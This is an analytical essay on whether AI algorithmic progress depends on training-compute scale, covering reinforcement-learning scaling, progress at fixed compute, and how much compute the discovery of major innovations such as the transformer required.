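The main reason to expect reinforcement learning to depend on scale is that larger pretraining runs raise a model's initial success rate. If a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, about one in seven groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will, and most of the compute is wasted. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been pointless on a model as weak as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then.

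*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested more sophisticated methods, including rewards for intermediate steps and incentives to try more varied answers, on a graph-search problem. All of them failed when the base model never solved the problem, but adding easier versions made learning possible.

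Partial credit is another solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, and only later required them to pass every test. For about 450 steps the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the problems, but it improved enough for the stricter reward to work afterwards. Easier problems, partial credit or better pretraining data can all provide the early success that reinforcement learning needs, so there is no fixed compute threshold for reaching it. For this reason, Millidge treats the success of reinforcement learning as partly a breakthrough in data.

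Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the effect of pretraining directly, in models small enough to train many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss predicted better final performance. Models pretrained on more games also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and this gain rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics when its pretraining data ranged from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

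For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. This is consistent with reinforcement learning helping more at larger scale. But it mainly improved the chance of solving a puzzle in a single attempt. When larger models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning hardly raised their chance of finding the solution at least once, and additional pretraining often helped more.

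The benefit of a larger base model may also level off. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more mathematics from the same compute and the same number of examples, but each increase in size added less, and the fitted curve approaches a maximum. If that holds for much larger models, reinforcement learning would depend strongly on scale only up to a point, which the best models may already have passed.

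### Methods that lead early and lose later

Reinforcement learning also has its own compute budget, and some methods use a large one better than others. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods, mainly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They described each training run by an S-shaped curve:

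R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems kept out of training, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply R rises.

Methods had different ceilings, so the one that led at low compute did not always lead at high compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but eventually gave better results. Using larger batches of problems had the same effect. A researcher who compared these options only in short runs would have picked the worse ones, although the early part of a stable curve often predicted the rest well.

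A difference in ceilings produces extreme scale-dependence. Calculating the model's final output with greater numerical precision, for example, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If two methods had these ceilings, both started at 0.20, and both had B = 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, the better method's gain would be 1.5 at 500 GPU-hours, 2.9 at 2,000 and 8.2 at 3,000. Beyond about 3,600, its success rate would exceed 0.52, which the other method couldn't reach with any amount of compute, so the gain would have no finite value.

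The gain from a change depends heavily on the baseline. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe and then removed them one at a time, most versions reached similar performance ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. The extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that recipe, but it helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. As with improvements to the transformer, several changes seem to fix overlapping problems.

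The larger model also outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the view that reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models, but the comparison excludes the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model.

These results make the payoff argument plausible for reinforcement learning, because companies scaled up reinforcement learning compute very quickly. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4. With a fixed stock of chips, this growth could continue for a while if companies moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and splitting the same total evenly would have allowed about 14 times as much. But a company can make that shift only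 once, and recent models have probably already made much of it.

### Reasoning models in units of pretraining compute

Byrnes lists reinforcement learning among the changes that are hard to express as efficiency. A commenter objected that its gains can be expressed that way, since a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. Ho and Berg (2025) had already made such an estimate in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a model with additional reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much, although they assumed that o1's reasoning training had added less than 20% to the total compute.

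Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. Some of the pairings are guesses. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described the newer model, used without extended thinking, as an "upgraded version" of the older one. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains tended to be in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

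Only about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from training. The other half came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A compute-equivalent gain in training doesn't count the computing power used to write those extra tokens. But for AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips, this thinking uses computing power that could have gone to experiments, so the practical gain is less than tenfold whenever the model needs to think at length.

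An estimate for one pair of models also cannot show how the gain changes with compute. For a base model with a hundredth of GPT-4o's compute, the gain could still be 10, or it could be close to 1. Forethought concludes that no existing work gives a clean function relating the gain from reinforcement learning to training compute, though it would be surprised if the gain did not depend on scale. The work by Shen and colleagues comes closest, because their fitted law predicts performance from model size, pretraining data and reinforcement learning compute. But the law describes chess models pretrained with less than 10^20 FLOP, and the check in mathematics used a single model size.

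A clean measurement of how post-training gains depend on scale would require applying the same post-training to base language models across a wide range of scales. Forethought notes that the results would still be hard to interpret, because many earlier choices about data and training also affect them. Reinforcement learning may help most by improving models' performance on tasks unlike those they practised on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The gains from post-training probably depend on scale, but nobody can yet say what share of recent progress this dependence explains.

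## How fast algorithms improve when training compute is held fixed

By definition, the gains from innovations already in use stop growing when compute stops growing, so premise 2 of the payoff argument holds for them. We still need evidence on how much progress would remain if compute were held fixed. Past rates of progress are a poor guide because they change with the choice of reference algorithm.

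### One series of models, two rates of progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates the problem with an imagined series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithms but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers. The 63% growth comes entirely from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which increases in larger runs.

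With the paper's fitted exponents, growth of 63% a year corresponds to training compute growing about 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute then grows almost sixfold a year when measured in LSTM terms (3.6 × 1.63) and 3.6-fold when measured in transformer terms. If training runs stopped growing, effective compute would stop growing by either measure. The 63% only reflects how poorly LSTMs use extra compute, so a freeze would not take away 63% a year on top of the lost growth in compute.

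Ho and colleagues found that algorithmic progress did not clearly slow after the transformer's release. But progress measured against 2016 algorithms would have appeared to continue even if all research had stopped in 2017.

The rate of 0% is probably too low, since it assumes that the gain from mixture-of-experts is the same at every scale. If that gain grows as Tian and colleagues measured, the series improves by about 14% a year relative to dense transformers. Both references are valid for different purposes, but a forecast of progress on fixed chips needs to use the best algorithm in use when the number of chips stops increasing, because new research would have to improve on that algorithm.

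### Holding compute at 10^18 FLOP

Forethought uses the first version of the paper to estimate that the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been only 155-fold if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did. Over those 96 months, a 155-fold gain is about 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months, while a 21,400-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, or one about every 7 months. On this estimate, growth in compute accounts for roughly half the speed of progress.

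The doubling times depend on the chosen start date. The LSTM in the paper is a generic design from 2012, and over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025 the same gains give doubling times of about 11 and 21 months, with the ratio between them unchanged.

The figure of 21,400 is out of date because the revised paper ends its totals in 2023 and lowers the main one to 3,360. Extending the revised total to 2025 at 63% a year gives about 9,000. For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the revised paper estimates total progress of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Interpolating between the 20-fold estimate and the 2023 total gives about 110-fold at 10^18 FLOP. From 2017 to 2025, gains of 9,000-fold and 110-fold correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 14 months. The revision therefore changes the totals considerably but hardly affects the comparison.

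Progress at fixed compute was less steady than even the slower rate implies. At 10^18 FLOP, most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers. Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data adds little near this scale, and the gains in the paper that don't vary with scale combine to only about 2.6-fold. Without the switch to transformers, the doubling time would be nearly six years.

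That figure understates total software progress because the paper's total leaves out better data. The 2026 experiment with yearly recipes and text collections is a more direct test. It started from GPT-2, so it covers only progress made after the switch to transformers. At 10^19 FLOP, new recipes and new text together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. New recipes alone had a doubling time of more than three years.

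| What the gain includes | Period | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All algorithms, growing compute (first version) | 2017–2025 | 21,400 | 7 months |
| All algorithms, 10^18 FLOP (first version) | 2017–2025 | 155 | 13 months |
| The same, without the switch to transformers | 2017–2025 | About 2.6 | About 70 months |
| Recipes and training text, 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | About 15 | 18 months |

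The last row uses benchmark scores and the others use loss, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that small-scale progress since 2019 has been real but slower than usually estimated, and mostly due to data.

### What a freeze would end

The choice of 10^18 FLOP matters as much as the decision to hold compute fixed. By the first version's curves, a developer with 2025 levels of compute in 2017 would have got the full 21,400-fold gain by replacing LSTMs with the algorithms of 2025, with no growth in compute. The figure of 155 is low because 10^18 FLOP is a small training run, and Forethought notes that each level of compute has its own doubling time.

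Freezing training compute today would hold it at a far higher level, perhaps 10^26 FLOP. Developers would keep the gains they already have at that scale and lose only the further growth in those gains that more compute would bring. For mixture-of-experts, that growth is 9 to 15% a year. More compute would also widen the transformer's advantage, but only over a design that no leading developer would still consider.

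Software-only acceleration therefore depends on how quickly new innovations arrive and how much each one helps at the scale where training compute is held fixed. The 21,400-fold gain includes years of growth in the benefits of old innovations, and the 155-fold gain measures new ones at too small a scale.

### Measuring progress against a recent algorithm

Davidson proposes a way to measure this rate. In his invented example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms, the company works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of larger runs, the company also trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

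Davidson guesses that companies usually do the first calculation, and concludes that the resulting bias is small. The measured exponents support this conclusion for innovations like mixture-of-experts, whose gain rises by a factor of only about 1.1 when compute triples. For an innovation whose gain grew as steeply as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, the factor would be about 1.5. In both cases the bias lasts only until the innovation becomes part of the reference, whereas it grows every year when the reference is a fixed LSTM.

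His conclusion depends on how companies measure progress, which is not public, and he calls on them to publish the data. The conclusion also does not validate the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who fitted one trend to models from 2012 to 2023.

Such observational estimates would have another problem even if every gain were the same at all scales. According to Epoch AI, the 2024 estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption can bias the result badly, because laboratories with better algorithms may also train larger models.

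Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as another in the same year and scores 10 points higher, but 4 of those points come from better software. A statistical model that assumes both laboratories have equally good software will attribute 10 points to a tenfold increase in compute, when the correct figure is 6. Now suppose that over the next year compute roughly triples, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and the best score rises by 12 points. The model will attribute 5 points to compute and 7 to software. At 10 points per tenfold increase, those 7 points are equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. The correct split is 3 points for compute and 9 for software, and at 6 points per tenfold increase, those 9 points are equivalent to a 32-fold increase.

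In this example the standard method underestimates software progress. It would overestimate progress if laboratories with better software tended to train smaller models, and the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B suggests that this may sometimes happen. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's argument allows for errors in both directions, and true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. The later Rosetta Stone estimate partly avoids the problem by comparing models within families that share their software.

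Growing training runs have less effect on estimates of catch-up progress. Each of Scher's trend lines uses the first model to reach the threshold as its reference, so the reference is recent, and later models on the line use less compute. A growing advantage over some old algorithm therefore cannot explain his median of 16-fold a year. But distillation can explain part of it, and the larger teacher models may be good because of growing compute.

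### Two readings of scale-dependence

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could either lower or raise the expected rate of progress with chips held fixed. The argument for a lower rate is that past progress at fixed compute was about half as fast as it had seemed. If the future resembles the past, forecasters should expect a doubling about every 13 months instead of the 8 they used to expect.

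The opposing case is that future progress may not resemble past progress. If innovations are scale-independent, researchers draw on a single set of them, which larger training runs do not change. If they are scale-dependent, each level of compute may add a new set of innovations that were useless or barely noticeable before. Researchers gradually work through each set as enough compute to explore it becomes more widely available. The number of useful innovations at 10^18 FLOP is then a poor guide to the number at 10^27 FLOP. Forethought suspects that there are more at larger scales, by analogy with organisations, since there is more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising 10.

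This second reading justifies more uncertainty but not, by itself, a higher estimate. A new stock could be smaller than the last, and the analogy with organisations is weak evidence about training algorithms. On this reading, timing also matters. If the number of chips stopped growing just after a large expansion, researchers would start with a stock they had hardly explored and could make rapid progress for a while. A long freeze would use up that stock without opening another, so fast progress in the first months would be a poor guide to how long an acceleration could last.

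One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make the permitted runs ten times as effective in about two years. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, this would take more than three and a half years. Forethought concludes that a limit on training compute would then remain effective for longer, and that the case for restricting research would be weaker.

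Forethought also expects attempts to slow algorithmic progress to fail when compute is growing quickly, because scale-dependent innovations become easier to notice as training runs grow. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. This concern applies to plans such as *AI 2040*, which proposes slowing algorithmic progress while raising the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035.

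### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The last two years are closer to a test, because AI models became much more capable while the size of training runs grew slowly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. From the release of the first reasoning models that September, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability.

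In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Some Claude models of 2026 advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses only 2.6 times as much compute as Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3.1 405B, whereas two years of growth at the 2014 to 2023 pace would have multiplied compute by about 20.

A 2.6-fold increase is too small for the payoff argument to explain much of this progress. Even a gain that grew as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would rise by a factor of only about 1.4. Most of the improvement in these models must have come from other sources, such as new algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning.

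OpenAI's models show how much can come from the last of these. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Pretraining has also improved since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same private code and found that their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. However, this trend doesn't show whether better algorithms or larger training runs caused the faster decline, and capability scores did not accelerate as much.

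According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and forecasts that a developer that placed no limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. If he is right, limits on the size of training runs would be much less effective than Forethought's argument suggests. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) raised the same worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

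The evidence from Claude has some gaps. Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning. But if a Claude model learned from a larger model's output, part of its capability came from a training run that its own total would normally leave out.

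Anthropic's total compute was not fixed, which is a more serious problem for using this record to predict software-only acceleration. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. To estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from experiment compute, Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. In that model, tripling experiment compute makes progress about 1.6 times as fast if research labour stays the same.

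In 2025 and 2026, companies found large improvements without much larger training runs, which counts against the payoff argument as an account of recent progress. It doesn't count against the discovery argument, because the companies had more and more compute to look for those improvements.

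## How much compute it took to discover the major innovations

The discovery argument depends on premise 3, that small experiments cannot reveal innovations whose payoff grows with compute. If that was true in the past, researchers needed large experiments to find the transformer, mixture-of-experts and similar advances. Most of the original papers describe their experiments in enough detail to estimate the compute used. Researchers who have reviewed these papers disagree about what they imply for premise 3.

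### Sorting innovations by where they help

In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if nobody made any more chips. This was the first version of the paper by Sanderson and colleagues, written by the same five researchers at the University of Chicago. They sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at high compute. They excluded methods such as spreading training over many chips, which make large runs possible but don't reduce the number of operations those runs need.

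They classed four innovations as compute-dependent: the transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. They classed three as compute-independent: layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range; rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of words as rotations; and FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention with fewer slow transfers to and from a chip's memory.

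This sorting relied mostly on published results and on which models had adopted each method. As co-author Josephson explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the team took a method's presence in only the largest models as a sign that it was compute-dependent. But developers adopt a method where they find it worth using, so adoption is poor evidence of how large an experiment someone would have needed to discover it.

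Foley and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from the machine translation results in the original 2017 paper. The basic transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and did at least as well as an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. A larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. The later version of their paper therefore puts the gain at 20 to 50 times. The upper figure overstates the gain because the older system was an ensemble, a set of separately trained models that work together, which uses a lot of compute for a modest improvement in accuracy.

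These figures weaken the case for calling the transformer compute-dependent, because the evidence that it helps enormously at "high" compute comes from two transformers that were tiny by current standards. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could train the larger one in about 16 hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses over four million times as much compute.

Foley and colleagues argue that the transformer helps little at low compute, citing Droppo and Elibol's study of speech models, in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes. For text, however, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a nearly eightfold advantage for the transformer even in runs of about 10^15 FLOP.

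### The experiments with small GPT-style models

Foley and colleagues also trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with and without some of the innovations. The settings they list imply that each model had about 50 million parameters and was trained on about 13 billion tokens, or roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP per run. They measured how much sooner each modified model reached the loss of the unmodified one.

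| Change | Estimated compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| FlashAttention | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| All three together | 3.0 to 3.1 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.9 |

The low figure for FlashAttention is an artefact of estimating operations by multiplying the number of training steps by the share of the chip's top speed in use. FlashAttention raised that share from 11.3% to 15.0%, so each step seemed to take more operations, although the method computes the same result as ordinary attention. Its real gain in operations is about 1x, or almost no saving, but it cut training time from 330 minutes to 250. If only steps are counted, the three changes together give a gain of about 3.5x, the same figure as in Josephson's essay and the later version of the paper.

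In that later version, Sanderson and colleagues repeated the test in a model with about 110 million parameters, roughly twice the size of the first. The combined gain was 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and different tuning might explain the drop. Still, these results give little support to the idea that the methods help equally at every scale.

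The experiments provide even less evidence about the compute-dependent group. The model was too small for mixture-of-experts, and the team could not get sparse attention to work reliably in the first version (a rough attempt gave a gain of about 0.5), leaving only multi-query attention. The later version covers both attention methods, with gains below 1 at both sizes, but neither version includes a model large enough to show the predicted benefit at high compute.

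### Josephson's conclusion and a critic's reply

From this work, Josephson concluded that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. He attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent innovations. That seems too high, because the team's own estimates give about three quarters on a logarithmic scale. He inferred that the speed of a software-only acceleration would depend on how easily AI systems could find more compute-dependent innovations.

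A critic replied on the forum version of the essay that the historical claim was false. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose main runs used around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of 2025. The critic suspected that the inventors had found the ideas with 5 to 100 times less compute than the main runs, which they then used to confirm them.

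Foley and colleagues partly concede the point for mixture-of-experts. They note that researchers had practical versions before the transformer made massive scaling possible. An early version, built on LSTMs, showed benefits similar to those of a later one whose smallest experiments used about 1,000 times as many operations per token.

The critic also objected that the experiments tested multi-query attention on training loss, which it is not meant to improve. Foley and colleagues argue that its benefits were not apparent at first because memory was not a major concern in small models. But they also report that in the original 2019 translation experiments, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with no loss of translation quality. Its inventor therefore measured a 12-fold speedup in a small model from the start. As the critic suggests, adoption was more likely slow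 because few people then cared how quickly a model could generate text.

The Chicago experiments also do not answer the critic's main question, whether small experiments can predict large gains, because none of them used a smaller model's results to predict a larger one's.

The reply has its own weakness, which the critic acknowledged. The three innovations were on the list because each was a large single advance, and large advances are the easiest to notice in small experiments. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and only occasionally 10 times. With the scaling exponent measured for the modern transformer, a tenfold gain lowers the reducible part of the loss by 19%, whereas a 1.2-fold gain lowers it by less than 2%, which a researcher could easily mistake for random variation between runs. If current progress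 comes mostly from small gains, the transformer's history is a poor guide to how researchers find them.

### What "small" means at a leading company

Josephson also answered Forethought's argument that progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became rarer. He called this a fair point but thought Forethought had overlooked how much larger "small" experiments had become. At a leading company, a small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks such experiments are probably large enough to identify promising compute-dependent innovations without constant frontier-scale runs.

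A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of their top speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 operations. This is 600 times the compute used for all the experiments in the transformer paper, and more than most university groups have access to. Josephson's point is therefore a good reason to expect companies with many chips to find more innovations than everyone else.

It is much weaker as an objection to software-only acceleration, because a company whose stock of chips stopped growing could still use the chips it already owned. With 100,000 H100s, it could run 1,000 of these experiments at once, each using about one four-thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. If experiments of this size are enough, near-frontier experiments are not needed, and premise 3 is wrong for a large company, though it may still hold for a university.

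A fixed supply of chips could still slow algorithmic progress, because researchers may need larger and larger experiments as they use up the easier ideas. Four compute-dependent innovations are too few to estimate that trend.

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett assembled such a sample to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. He selected 36 innovations that developers had used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models on which these were based, rather than choosing famous papers. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model the researchers had trained for the original paper, including those for ablations, and noted the speed of their hardware.

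The table gives ten examples, with hardware speed converted into the equivalent number of H100s. A dash means the paper did not provide enough information.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original paper | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to split text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
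| ZeRO | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | – |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek's compact form of attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | – |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | – |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to discover. The published experiments behind all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

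Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute limits. About half of the papers used no more operations than it took to train GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP). About half would have been possible with hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The hardware figure is the less reliable of the two, because the hardware's speed is missing for 13 innovations, including most of those that took the most operations. Of the other 23, 14 needed no more than eight H100s. Eight of the nine that needed more are ways to fit a large training run onto the available chips or spread it across them, and the ninth is a method for training with less precise numbers. Hardly any of these nine are ideas for reaching a lower loss with fewer operations. Researchers with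 limited hardware can also run it for longer. In a year, eight H100s at 40% of their top speed could perform about 10^23 operations, more than all but seven of the papers used.

A limit on operations would have affected recent work much more than older work. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have been possible with GPT-2's training compute, at least as their developers tested them. Seven of the eight took over 6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 1,500 times as much as the transformer. Across the catalogue, excluding innovations that took negligible compute, operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, at which point strict limits might start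 to slow progress.

It is much less clear that new innovations require this much compute. Researchers who have more chips tend to run bigger experiments, and Barnett found that the number of operations rose with the speed of the available hardware. He stresses that his figures measure how much compute researchers used, and that less would probably have been enough. DeepSeek, for example, was about to rely on its new form of attention in its own large models, so it had a practical reason to test it in models that size.

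Compute for these experiments has also grown more slowly than compute for training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If both trends held from 2017 to 2024, the experiments behind a typical innovation became about 30 times smaller relative to a typical notable training run. That would be surprising if discoveries required a fixed share of frontier compute, but not if the compute they required grew more slowly. Even slower growth would become a problem if researchers had a fixed number of chips. During a software-only acceleration, the compute required would presumably rise with each round of discoveries rather than each year, so researchers might reach the limit of their chips quickly.

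### What the published papers leave out

Barnett's totals come from successful papers, so they omit failed experiments. If there were ten failed attempts of the same size for every success, the total for the catalogue would rise from 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^25. With a hundred, it would be about 1.5 × 10^26, or four times the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has published the real ratio, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out. Failed experiments may well be smaller on average, because researchers can stop them early.

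The totals also omit most of the later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale. The catalogue includes one such check, DeepSeek's test of training a model to fill in a missing passage in the middle of a text. It took 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 6.6 × 10^22 in the original paper. Refining an idea can take far more compute than inventing it. The paper that introduced rotary embeddings used just under 10^20 FLOP, but a later adjustment that made them work better on long texts took about 100 times as much.

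Innovations that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret are missing too, and these companies can run the largest experiments. Post-training innovations are also missing, and post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining at the time. DeepSeek and Meta may also have been more likely to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight. A new number format counts as much as the transformer, so "half of the innovations" could mean much more or much less than half of the progress. Estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allow a rough weighting. The paper attributes 72% of the total gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, whose inventors used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. By this measure, most of the progress came from an idea that researchers found with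 very little compute.

The same estimates attribute 16% to Chinchilla scaling, which took more than 2,000 times as much compute to discover. It is a better example for premise 3 than any that Josephson gives, because Kaplan and colleagues erred partly because they used small models. But other choices also contributed, so more careful small experiments might have avoided at least some of the error.

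Even a complete list of successful innovations would omit any that researchers discarded too early. Foley and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing how the company's researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the successful ones at medium scale, and then move the survivors into larger experiments. An innovation that makes small models worse would fail at the first stage, and nobody would learn that it helped large ones. If researchers everywhere select ideas this way, nearly all known innovations will have looked good in small experiments, whether or not there are valuable ones that don't. The history of the transformer shows that small experiments can reveal an innovation whose gain grows with compute, but it can't establish how many such innovations researchers have missed.

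### Having an idea and knowing that it will scale

Josephson writes of the compute needed to "develop and validate" an innovation, but the two tasks require very different amounts. The 2017 experiments showed that the transformer translated better than earlier systems and took less compute to train. They provided no evidence about models trained with a million times more compute. That evidence came from years of larger runs, many of which developers did to build useful models rather than to test the design. No one has estimated what share of that compute was needed to establish that the transformer would scale.

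The discovery looks easier in hindsight than it was, because anyone who repeats the small experiments today already knows which design to test. A researcher in 2017 had to choose among many designs with promising results in small tests. An AI researcher with a fixed supply of chips would face the same choice with far more candidates.

A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed can carry out 4 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to repeat all the calculations in the transformer paper every second. A test with 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run, would take all of the chips about seven hours. The company could run roughly 1,250 such tests a year if it did nothing else, but it would also need chips to run its AI researchers and train its models. With a fixed number of chips, it would have ample compute to try new ideas at the scale of 2017, but AI researchers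 could easily propose more than 1,250 ideas a year. Whether the larger tests became a bottleneck would depend on how many of those ideas the researchers could accept or reject without them.

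## Whether small experiments can predict results at large scale

AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to judge most ideas from runs thousands or millions of times smaller than a frontier training run. These small runs can lead them to reject an idea that would have helped a large model, or to approve one that is useless at that scale. Only the first error loses innovations, and premise 3 of the discovery argument depends on that error. The second wastes large experiments, which matters for premise 4.

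### How a ladder of model sizes works

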